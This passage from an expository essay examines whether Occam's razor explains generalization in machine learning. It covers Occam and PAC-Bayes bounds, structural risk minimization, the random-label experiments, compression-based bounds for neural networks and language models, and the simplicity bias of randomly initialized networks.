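The bound suggests a way to choose between rules, which is to pick the one with the lowest sum of training error and permitted gap. Suppose a 100-bit rule fails on 8 percent of the sample and a 1,000-bit rule fails on only 2 percent, and suppose these shares stay the same as the sample grows. At 95 percent confidence, the limits on true error are:

| Examples | 100-bit rule | 1,000-bit rule | Choice |
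|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.0% | 20.7% | 100-bit rule |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 7.9% | 1,000-bit rule |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6% | 3.9% | 1,000-bit rule |

The learner prefers the short rule while data are scarce and switches to the longer one once there are enough data to support it. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Grünwald calls such a preference a strategy, which can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false.

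The method is a special case of structural risk minimization, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The general version also covers classes with too many rules to give each one a finite codeword, such as temperature thresholds that can be any real number. The theory therefore measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "frost if the temperature is below $t$" can label a single evening either way, but if two evenings have different temperatures, no such rule predicts frost only for the warmer one. The class therefore has a VC dimension of 1, although it contains infinitely many rules. Sine waves of adjustable frequency also have a single parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for every $n$, they can label some set of $n$ points in every possible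 way.

To use structural risk minimization, one arranges the rules in a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \ldots$, each with a finite VC dimension, and gives the classes weights $w(n)$ that add up to at most 1. The learner then picks the rule $h$ and the class $H_n$ containing it that minimize

$$L_S(h) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) + \ln\frac{1}{w(n)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If each class contains only one rule, the VC dimension is the same for all of them and only the weights matter. With weights of $2^{-|h|}$, this is in essence the method in the table.

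### Whether simplicity does the work

The union bound requires only that the shares add up to at most $\delta$. The rules with large shares need not be simple. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recognised this in 1978, nine years before the article by Blumer and colleagues. He showed that hypotheses from a class of short sentences are more credible when they fit the data, but added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis" (quoted in Sterkenburg's earlier *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). Any other class of the same size would have given the same results.

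*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi 2010) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd class. It numbers all classification rules in some fixed order and, given $n$ examples, considers only the rules whose serial number is $m^{m^m}$ for a prime $m$ no greater than $n$. Most of these rules are gigantic programs. Even for $m = 7$, the serial number is about 2.3 million bits long. But there are only 1,229 primes up to 10,000, so 10,000 examples leave only 1,229 rules to consider. If one of them labels every example correctly, then at 95 percent confidence its true error is at most about 0.1 percent. The limit for a 100-bit rule with the same record was 0.7 percent, because there are vastly more 100-bit rules.

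Some participants in the LessWrong discussion replied that Shalizi's rules do have short descriptions, since anyone who has the list of 1,229 rules can specify one of them with 11 bits. cousin_it answered that the list itself can be as hard to describe as one likes, and Shalizi notes that a random list of about the same size would work equally well. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, describing the list adds a fixed length that matters less as the data grow. But, as with the choice of universal machine, this is little help to someone with a limited sample.

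The reply about 11-bit descriptions is correct, but it implies the main point, that a suitable code can give short codewords to the members of any short list, just as it did for the gardener's rule about the neighbour's cat. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw the same conclusion in their textbook, writing that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

The gardener has to choose the codewords before seeing the data. Otherwise, the gardener could write a rule that lists what happened on each of the sixty evenings and give it a one-bit codeword. The bound would then appear to guarantee that the rule predicts well, even though it makes no predictions about new evenings. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply in this case, because the sample determined which rule the gardener tested.

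In 2020, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this argument against Blumer and colleagues. An Occam algorithm in effect searches the $C$ simplest hypotheses, for some number $C$. Herrmann described an "anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the $C$ most complex ones. The proof depends only on $C$, so the anti-Occam algorithm needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm. Herrmann argued that both algorithms rely on the unstated assumption that the restricted set contains a hypothesis close enough to the truth to fit the data.

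### Occam algorithms as a practical choice

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an Occam algorithm does not need Herrmann's assumption. Its length limit $\ell(f)^c m^\alpha$ is always at least $\ell(f)$, so the rule $f$ that produced the labels is always among the candidates. Someone who does not know the length of $f$ can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits. But an arbitrary list such as Shalizi's contains $f$ only by luck, or because whoever wrote the list already knew something about $f$.

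One could repair the anti-Occam algorithm by letting it search every rule above a certain length. The search would then include $f$ if $f$ is long, but also far too many other rules. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{2^{20}}$ possible rules, and nearly all of them are long. For a true error of at most 5 percent, the union bound would require about 14 million examples, although there are only about a million different combinations of inputs. A search through all rules of up to 100 bits would need about 1,400 examples.

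Keinath-Esmail and Louis also object that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined, because if the hypotheses have infinitely many descriptions, none of them is the most complex. This objection is less convincing, because it depends on how one sets up the descriptions. In a later comment on the exchange, Shalizi says that the anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on the representation, and that the same is true of Occam algorithms.

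The argument about including $f$ is better, but it supports any ordering that eventually reaches every rule. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this. They say that any discrete quantity with a lowest possible value could replace description length, which is merely convenient. They see the basis for Occam algorithms as pragmatic, because the algorithms give people who know little about a problem a manageable way to search. They agree with Herrmann that this does not make simple hypotheses more credible. They suspect that the remarks about Occam's razor in the 1987 article were "decorative prose", not meant as philosophy.

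Herrmann had also said that it would be more interesting to show the converse, that any learnable class can be learned by an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class. They took the rule produced by any successful learner and added a list of the examples it got wrong. The patched rule fits the whole sample, and the list is short if the original rule made few mistakes. The length of their patched rule depended on the confidence level. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed this dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

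For these classes, then, being able to learn from random examples goes together with being able to compress them. This does connect simplicity to learning, but it does not show that an Occam algorithm learns better than the original algorithm.

### The case for simple classes

Sterkenburg's "core argument", which concerns classes and not individual hypotheses, has two premises:

1. To have a guarantee that the training error indicates the true error, and that the best-fitting rule is close to the best in its class, one must use a simple class.
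2. One should aim to have these guarantees.

Therefore, one should keep the class simple. The first premise rests on the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. A class has these guarantees, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a lower VC dimension gives stronger guarantees. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because it justifies simplicity only as a means to reliable learning.

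The argument avoids part of the objection about codes. VC dimension depends on which labellings the rules produce, not on how anyone writes the rules, so changing the code cannot change it. Grünwald similarly rejects the view that any ordering of hypotheses is as good as any other. No choice of weights can make all second-degree polynomials simpler than all first-degree ones, because the second-degree polynomials are a richer set.

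But this is an unusual sense of "simple". A class of ten wildly oscillating curves has a VC dimension of at most 3, because labelling four points in every possible way takes sixteen rules. Shalizi's 1,229 gigantic programs have a VC dimension of at most 10. The core argument therefore supports using his list as much as it supports using an equally small class of short programs. Sterkenburg acknowledges that small classes can consist of complicated hypotheses, but he suggests that the two kinds of simplicity often coincide in practice because there are fewer simple hypotheses than complex ones, so a class of simple hypotheses tends to be small.

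The second premise needs a limit, because the simplest class contains a single rule and would leave the gardener nothing to learn. The true error of the chosen rule is the error of the best rule in the class plus any extra error from not choosing that best rule. A smaller class tends to reduce the extra error, but its best rule may be worse. Sterkenburg says that prior knowledge has to determine how small the class should be. If the gardener knows too little to choose a small class, the core argument is of little use.

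### Regularization and the charge of circularity

The second form of Sterkenburg's argument is for learners in this position. They can use a very rich class, divide it into a sequence of simpler ones, and apply structural risk minimization, which is a form of regularization. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants guarantees for a class too rich for the core argument has to trade some fit for simplicity.

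The philosopher John Norton would say that this only works if the sequence matches the facts. He thinks appeals to simplicity stand in for background knowledge about the subject. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared a learner that penalizes complexity with one that does not. The first learner had better guarantees if the truth was in the simple class, and the second did if it was in the complex class. This suggests that a preference for simplicity is a bet that the truth is simple.

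Sterkenburg replies that the odds make it a good bet even for someone who has no opinion about the truth. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, all with equal weight. The alternative is to pick the best-fitting rule from the largest class, without a penalty. At 95 percent confidence, his formulas give these guarantees relative to that alternative:

| VC dimension of the class that contains the best rule | Margin of error, compared with no penalty |
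|---|---|
| 1 | 71% smaller |
| 25 | 44% smaller |
| 100 | 2% larger |

The margin is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes, so a learner gains a great deal if lucky and loses very little if unlucky.

This comparison is not enough by itself, because if the guarantee without a penalty was too weak to be useful, the unlucky learner's slightly weaker guarantee is not useful either. Sterkenburg therefore adds that learners can usually tell whether they have been lucky. If the chosen rule comes from an early class and fits well, the learner has reason to trust it. If it fits badly or comes from a late class, the sequence was probably a poor choice and the learner should try another. Strictly speaking, the new attempt needs fresh data, because a sequence chosen in response to the old sample is not fixed in advance.

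Sterkenburg points out a gap in the argument. He proves that picking the best-fitting rule cannot provide the required guarantee for a class with infinite VC dimension, but he has no proof that every successful method must trade fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests rules on parts of the data set aside for this purpose, might be an exception. He also does not claim that the argument applies to every deep learning method, and neural networks represent such large classes that bounds based on class size are useless.

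A more serious limitation is that the theory doesn't determine which classes should come first. Polynomials have a natural order by degree, but someone could divide them differently and get the same kind of guarantee. Sterkenburg accepts that his argument doesn't support any general advice to prefer straight lines to parabolas. A learner who put Shalizi's gigantic programs in the first class would almost never be lucky, although they would also lose little by being unlucky.

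## The PAC-Bayes account

Guarantees based on the size of a class of rules are of little use for neural networks, which can fit almost any labels. In PAC-Bayes, the learner fixes a prior before seeing the data, and the guarantee depends instead on how much weight that prior gives to rules like the ones the learner ends up with. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which also describes the Occam bound's guarantee.

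### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. There were 50,000 training photographs, and one of the networks had about 1.65 million parameters. The researchers then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings:

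| Training labels | Correct on training photographs | Correct on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

The network trained on random labels got 10 percent of the new photographs right, the same as guessing would. Training on random labels took longer only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95 percent of the random labels.

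So the size of the class can't explain why the network did well with true labels. If the network could compute only a small class of functions, its training error would have been close to its true error, and it would have failed to fit the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that the experiment also rules out the idea that training only ever reaches a simple part of a large class, because training reached functions that fit the random labels. The success doesn't depend on regularization either. The figures in the table come from training without it, and adding it raised accuracy on new photographs only to 89 percent.

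Fitting the training data perfectly is called interpolation, and classical statistics treats it as a warning sign. If chance makes even the best frost rule wrong on 5 percent of evenings, a rule that fits every recorded evening has a generalization gap of at least 5 percentage points, however many records there are. Yet more flexible learners often do better. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a pattern called double descent. As a learner becomes more flexible, its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak around the point where it can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again.

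Curve fitting shows how this can happen. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, so if the measurements contain errors, it may swing wildly to hit every point. With a hundred coefficients, many polynomials fit, and the learner can pick a smooth one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives essentially this explanation, and adds that larger models do not always generalize better. Researchers have worked out the error curve exactly for linear regression and some other simple models, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) there is still no complete theory. The learner's choice among the functions that fit seems to matter more than how many functions it could have computed.

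### McAllester's bound

In 1999, David McAllester proved a bound for learners whose belief is spread over many rules. Let $P$ be a prior over rules, fixed before the data arrive, and let $Q$ be the learner's belief afterwards. The learner makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from $Q$, so its training error $L_S(Q)$ and true error $L_D(Q)$ are averages over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples of $m$ examples, every $Q$ satisfies

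$$L_D(Q) \;\le\; L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner has moved from the prior. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on rules that $P$ gave little weight. Dividing it by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

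The learner can choose $Q$ in any way after seeing the data and does not have to use Bayes' rule. As with the Occam bound, the examples must be i.i.d., but the prior need not be true.

In the gardener's code, each rule with a single condition has a weight of 1/512, so committing to one of them takes 9 bits. Suppose eight neighbouring thresholds for the dusk temperature fit the records about equally well. Spreading $Q$ evenly over all eight takes only $\log_2 \frac{1/8}{1/512} = 6$ bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, describe this as getting bits back for not caring which good rule one ends up with. The reduction can be large for neural networks, because small changes to their parameters often make almost no difference to their predictions.

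The proof has four steps. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the generalization gap of rule $h$.

1. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality makes large gaps very rare. It follows that the average of $e^{(2m-1)\Delta(h)^2}$ over all possible samples is at most $4m$.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so averaging over the prior as well still gives at most $4m$. A positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the prior average on the actual sample is at most $4m/\delta$.
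3. The average under $Q$ can be much larger than the average under $P$ only if $Q$ is far from $P$. For example, if $Q$ is $P$ restricted to a set with one thousandth of the weight, its average is at most a thousand times as large. In general, the average of $(2m-1)\Delta(h)^2$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(4m/\delta)$.
4. Dividing by $2m-1$ and taking the square root gives the bound, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and $\ln 4$ is less than 2.

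If the learner puts all its belief on one rule $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. With the prior $P(h) = 2^{-|h|}$, this equals $|h|\ln 2$, the same term as in the Occam bound. The rest of the formula differs slightly, so for a 100-bit rule and 10,000 examples the permitted gap is 6.5 percentage points instead of 6.0.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 50,000 examples, and rules that fit all of them have a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of the prior's weight. Let $Q$ be the prior restricted to these rules. Its training error is zero, and its divergence from the prior is $1000 \ln 2 \approx 693$. At 95 percent confidence, the true error is at most

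$$\sqrt{\frac{693 + \ln(50{,}000/0.05) + 2}{99{,}999}} \approx 0.084,$$

or 8.4 percent. A sharper version of the theorem, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, lowers this to 1.4 percent.

The calculation does not use the number of rules in the class, so the class can be infinite and can contain rules that fit any labels at all. No single rule needs a short description either, because the limit depends on the total weight of the rules that fit. The limit of 8.4 percent applies to the average true error of those rules, so some of them may have a higher error. But rules with a true error above 16.8 percent can have at most half of the total weight of the rules that fit, because otherwise the average would exceed 8.4 percent.

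The guarantee is much weaker for random labels. There are $2^{50{,}000}$ ways to label 50,000 examples with zeros and ones, so a typical random labelling can't get much more than $2^{-50{,}000}$ of the prior's weight. With that fraction, even the sharper version guarantees only that the error is at most slightly over 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same class of functions can therefore have a strong guarantee on real labels and no useful one on random labels, whereas a bound based only on the size of the class would be the same for both.

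### Flexible theories and marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians call this fraction the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the observed data. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, describes it as the average fit over the prior, as opposed to the best fit. In the example, each rule either fits all the labels or does not, so the average is the fraction of the weight on rules that fit. Fortuin also cites a 2016 result by Pascal Germain and colleagues that minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximizing the marginal likelihood, under certain conditions on the loss and when Bayes' rule supplies $Q$.

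The marginal likelihood leads to a version of Occam's razor without a universal prior. One divides belief evenly among broad theories, then divides each theory's share among its specific hypotheses. A flexible theory contains many hypotheses, so each gets a small share. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani discussed this approach for machine learning in 2000, and Leah Henderson discussed it for the philosophy of science in 2014. A LessWrong post, *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, proposes it as an alternative to Solomonoff's method.

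Suppose the gardener considers two theories. In the first, frost depends only on the temperature at dusk, with 32 possible thresholds. In the second, it depends on temperature and humidity, with 32 thresholds for each and so 1,024 combinations. The gardener gives each theory a probability of 1/2. If one rule from the first theory and four from the second fit all the records, the marginal likelihoods are 1/32 and 4/1,024, or 1/256. The first theory is now eight times as likely as the second, although the gardener began with no preference between them. The second theory is less likely because more of its probability was on patterns of frost that did not occur.

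Like the Occam bound, this argument works for a single garden, but its result depends on what we count as a theory. If the gardener treats all 1,056 rules as separate theories with equal weight, the same records favour the humidity rules by four to one. The LessWrong post acknowledges this problem with the example of Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy, which could be two theories or two versions of a single theory on which planets move in circles. The post guesses that reasonable ways of separating theories would still constrain our inferences a lot. That seems plausible for astronomy, but the method does not ensure it.

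Flexibility in this sense is also different from the number of parameters. In his 2006 textbook, Christopher Bishop reports that the marginal likelihood favours polynomials of intermediate degree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes this to a prior that lets all the coefficients vary equally. If the prior instead makes the coefficients of higher powers likely to be small, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

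In the Bayesian account, the gardener can call the temperature theory more probable only if the prior states what the gardener believes. With enough randomly chosen evenings, the PAC-Bayes bound can turn the same fraction into a limit on future errors, even if the gardener considers the prior false.

### Bounds for actual networks

A bound is called vacuous if it permits an error of 100 percent or more. The Occam bound is vacuous when applied directly to the network from the random-label experiment. At 32 bits per parameter, the network's description is about 53 million bits long, and with 50,000 examples the permitted gap is about 1,900 percent. A useful bound requires either a much shorter description or a belief spread over many parameter settings.

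In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images from the MNIST collection. They then replaced each trained parameter value with a normal distribution around it, and adjusted these distributions to make the PAC-Bayes bound as low as possible. They centred the prior on the random values the parameters had before training. For networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on the error were between 16 and 22 percent, while the measured error was about 3 percent.

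When they trained one of these networks on random labels, the divergence from the prior rose from about 7,400 to 290,000 bits, and the bound became vacuous. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, although on true labels it is five to seven times the measured error.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, shortened the description. They removed most of a trained network's parameters, rounded the rest to a few values, and counted the bits needed to store the result. They then subtracted some bits because the network tolerated small random changes to its parameters. Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by training them along a small number of random directions in the space of parameters, so that a short list of numbers determined the whole network. Their best digit classifier took up 0.38 kilobytes,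 compared with 6.23 for the earlier one. The bounds below hold at 95 percent confidence or slightly more, with priors that do not depend on the training data:

| Task | Source | Error from guessing | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two groups of digits | Dziugaite and Roy | 50% | 16.1% (best network) |
| MNIST, ten digits | Zhou and colleagues | 90% | 46% |
| MNIST, ten digits | Lotfi and colleagues | 90% | 11.6% |
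| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | 90% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes | Lotfi and colleagues | 99% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | Zhou and colleagues | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues | 99.9% | 93.5% |

Most of these bounds are far above the networks' actual error. The pruned ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues misclassified about 40 percent of held-out photographs, while its bound was 96.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 58.2 percent, and a different network, the regularized one from the random-label experiment, had an error of about 11 percent. The bounds are more useful as evidence that compressibility is related to generalization than as estimates of error.

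Other experiments support that connection. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound was 100 percent no matter how they compressed the network. They also tested convolutional networks, which are designed for images and rely on local patterns. When they destroyed those patterns by rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same way, these networks lost their advantage over plain ones and their bounds got worse. Zhou and colleagues proved a partial converse, that a learner which tends to overfit must retain information about its training examples, which limits how far anyone can compress its output.

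Lotfi and colleagues also report a bound of 16.6 percent for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as an example of how tight such bounds can be. But the prior for this bound came from a network trained on part of the data, so the remaining data mostly serve to test that network. The researchers found that an ordinary test on held-out examples gave bounds about as good, and they conclude that such a bound does not explain how the first network learned to generalize. The 58.2 percent figure is therefore the relevant one for explaining why simplicity works.

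Language models posed further problems because their usual loss has no upper limit, whereas the standard bounds need one, and because successive tokens (words or pieces of words) are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first non-vacuous bounds for these models, which treat each document as one example. The researchers had to restrict training to changes in the network that a short list of numbers could describe. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens as examples instead, so the same text provides a much larger sample. Wilson reports that this method and later work by Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) give non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters.

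Some of the newer bounds also become tighter as models grow. This removes a weakness of the 2022 bounds, which favoured networks with fewer parameters even though larger ones tend to generalize better. According to Wilson, the work by Finzi and colleagues accounts for the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe empirically how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters and training text.

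### The case that this explains deep learning

Wilson argues that these results largely explain the random-label experiment and double descent. Learners can use a very flexible class of functions rather than a small one, together with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions that does not rule out any others.

His simplest example is a polynomial of high degree $J$ whose coefficients $w_j$ minimize

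$$-\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term measures how badly the polynomial $f$ fits the data, and the second penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner picks a line or something very close. If they are pure noise, a polynomial of degree 150 can still fit every point. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalized one and with a parabola, on three problems of different complexity. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size. So a model that most students could program also fits noise perfectly and generalizes on structured data.

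Zhang and colleagues later proposed testing any theory of generalization by whether its measure differs between real and random labels. VC dimension fails because it does not depend on the labels. PAC-Bayes bounds pass, as Dziugaite and Roy's results show. The marginal likelihood also passes, since it fell steadily as Wilson and Pavel Izmailov replaced more CIFAR-10 labels with random ones.

Wilson presents the calculation as easy. One trains a network by any method, measures its training error and compressed file size, and puts both into the bound. He uses Solomonoff's weights as the prior without having to assume that the universe comes from a short program. He also accepts that much about deep learning remains unexplained, including why larger networks seem to compress better.

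### The gap between classes and individual functions

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn object that explanations like Wilson's shift the word "simple" from classes of functions to single functions. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class to a small generalization gap, whatever the data are like. In the newer explanations, the class is very complex, and the learner picks a simple function from those that fit the data. They know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the choice of language, to generalization. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

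PAC-Bayes bounds seem to be a counterexample, since they apply to individual networks. The philosophers reply that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues do appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

The objection is right about what needs explaining, but it does not make the guarantees less reliable. A 16 percent bound on a network's error rate holds whether or not the world is simple, because the researchers have already measured how far the network is from the prior.

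The contrast between classes and individual functions is also less sharp than it appears. The 0.38-kilobyte digit classifier takes roughly 3,000 bits, and there are fewer than $2^{3001}$ descriptions of at most 3,000 bits. Saying that a network has such a description therefore places it in a small class, much as structural risk minimization does. The philosophers themselves observe that Wilson's main theorem is essentially structural risk minimization with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity.

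Like the Occam bound, the PAC-Bayes bound does not explain why the trained network has a short description. It holds for whatever the training procedure returns, so it gives no reason to expect training to find a compressible network. The random-label experiment shows that the same procedure can find functions that are not compressible. Whether it finds compressible ones on real data depends on how networks are built and what the data are like, and both are empirical questions.

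## The empirical account: simplicity bias in neural networks

Since 2018, the physicist Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford have argued that training tends to find compressible networks mainly because of a bias present before training starts. They found that a network with random parameters usually computes a simple function.

### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map can take many settings of a network's parameters to the same function. So even if every setting is equally likely, some functions can be much more likely than others.

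A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. Suppose the gardener gives it two facts about an evening, whether the sky is clear and whether the air is still. The neuron starts with a number $b$, adds $w_1$ if the sky is clear and $w_2$ if the air is still, and predicts frost if the total is above zero. There are four kinds of evening and so 16 possible rules. If the gardener draws $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, some of the rules have these probabilities:

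| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never frost | 27.1% |
| Always frost | 27.1% |
| Frost if the sky is clear | 4.2% |
| Frost if the sky is clear or the air is still | 4.2% |
| Frost if the sky is clear and the air is still | 2.1% |
| Frost if exactly one of the two is true | 0% |

If all 16 rules were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25 percent, but the two constant rules are much more common. A single neuron cannot compute the last rule, although larger networks can. The match with simplicity is only rough, since the "or" rule is twice as likely as the "and" rule even though the two are about equally easy to describe.

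For a larger network, researchers estimate these probabilities by sampling. They draw random parameters, record the label the network gives to every input, and repeat this millions of times. Then they compare each function's frequency with its complexity.

### The simplicity-bias bound

The reason to expect a connection between frequency and complexity comes from the coding theorem, a result about universal computers. Suppose coin tosses determine the program, and programs form a prefix-free code. If $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of an output $x$, the probability $P(x)$ of getting that output satisfies

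$$2^{-K(x)} \;\le\; P(x) \;\le\; 2^{-K(x)+c},$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $x$. The lower limit is the weight of the shortest program for $x$. The upper limit, which Leonid Levin proved, is harder to show. It means that all the longer programs for $x$ together add only a limited factor.

The theorem does not apply directly to a neural network, which is not a universal computer, and no algorithm can calculate $K(x)$. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. Someone who knows the map can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give each output a prefix-free codeword of about $\log_2 (1/P(x))$ bits, as with any prior. The codeword and a description of the map together specify the output. If the map has a short description,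 the two together are only slightly longer than the codeword, so a frequent output must have low complexity.

Dingle and colleagues then replaced $K(x)$ with a computable estimate $\tilde K(x)$, which gives the simplicity-bias bound:

$$P(x) \;\lesssim\; 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}.$$

The constants $a > 0$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the output. If $a$ is 1, raising the complexity by 10 bits lowers the limit about a thousandfold. One can estimate $a$ without sampling, by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest value of $\tilde K$. The derivation requires several conditions:

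- The map is much simpler than a typical output.
- There are many outputs, and far more inputs than outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- Few outputs look random while having a short program, as the digits of π do, because the estimate would be much too high for them.

The bound worked well for models of RNA folding, plant growth and the daily rhythm in cells. In the last model, 2 percent of the outputs accounted for half of the inputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists many later examples, including protein structures and neural networks.

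Dingle and colleagues also give an example in which simplicity bias does not appear. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, then turned each number in the result into a 1 or a 0 according to its sign. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The matrix has 1,024 random entries, so the map is much more complex than any of its outputs. A layer of a neural network performs much the same operation, but in the parameter-function map the weights are the input, and only the network's architecture is fixed. An architecture has a short description, so the bound should apply.

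The bound allows some simple outputs to be rare. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), these outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these rare outputs have little probability in total. The bound implies that if some outputs are much more likely than others, the likely ones are simple, but it does not prove that a given map has such a bias.

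For $\tilde K$, the researchers mostly use a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that looks for repeated patterns. It goes through a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. If $N_w(x)$ is the number of words in a string $x$ of $n$ bits, and $x'$ is the same string backwards, then

$$C_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 n \cdot \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(x')}{2}.$$

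Strings with only zeros or only ones are an exception and get the value $\log_2 n$. A function's complexity is that of the string formed by its labels for all inputs in a fixed order. If each input has seven digits, each 0 or 1, there are 128 labels, and "Always 0" has a complexity of $\log_2 128 = 7$. "Copy the first digit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which split into three words (a zero, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining ones), so its complexity is $3 \times 7 = 21$.

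### Random networks with seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports the first of the Oxford experiments. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Its neurons were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative total with zero and leave a positive one unchanged. There are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) yes-or-no functions of seven such inputs, and the network can compute almost all of them.

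The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, or about 1.1 percent for the most common. If this formula holds for every function, the most likely one is about $10^{39}$ times as likely as the least likely, though a sample of ten billion can test the formula only for the most common functions.

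All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. They also tended to have short Boolean expressions, which combine the inputs with "and", "or" and "not". Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made very little difference. The researchers also tested a larger network, a convolutional one with four layers, and treated its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the function. Lempel–Ziv complexity does not suit photographs, so they measured complexity by how many photographs the network would label differently after a small change to the pixels. Again, the more complex labellings were less probable.

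When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network on part of a function, it predicted the rest well if the function was simple and badly if it was complex. We would expect this if the bias explains generalization, but it is weak evidence. All the networks they compared had nearly the same bias, so some other property could have been responsible.

### From order to chaos

A later experiment, reported in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), changed the strength of the bias in networks whose neurons apply the tanh function, which squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. Similar inputs give similar results in every layer if the network's random weights are small, but small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer if the weights are large. The bias towards simple functions is weaker in this second regime, which physicists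 call chaotic.

The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and again took seven yes-or-no inputs. The researchers drew the initial weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks fitted all 64 labels, then tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit those 64 labels, and one picked at random would on average do no better than guessing on the other combinations.

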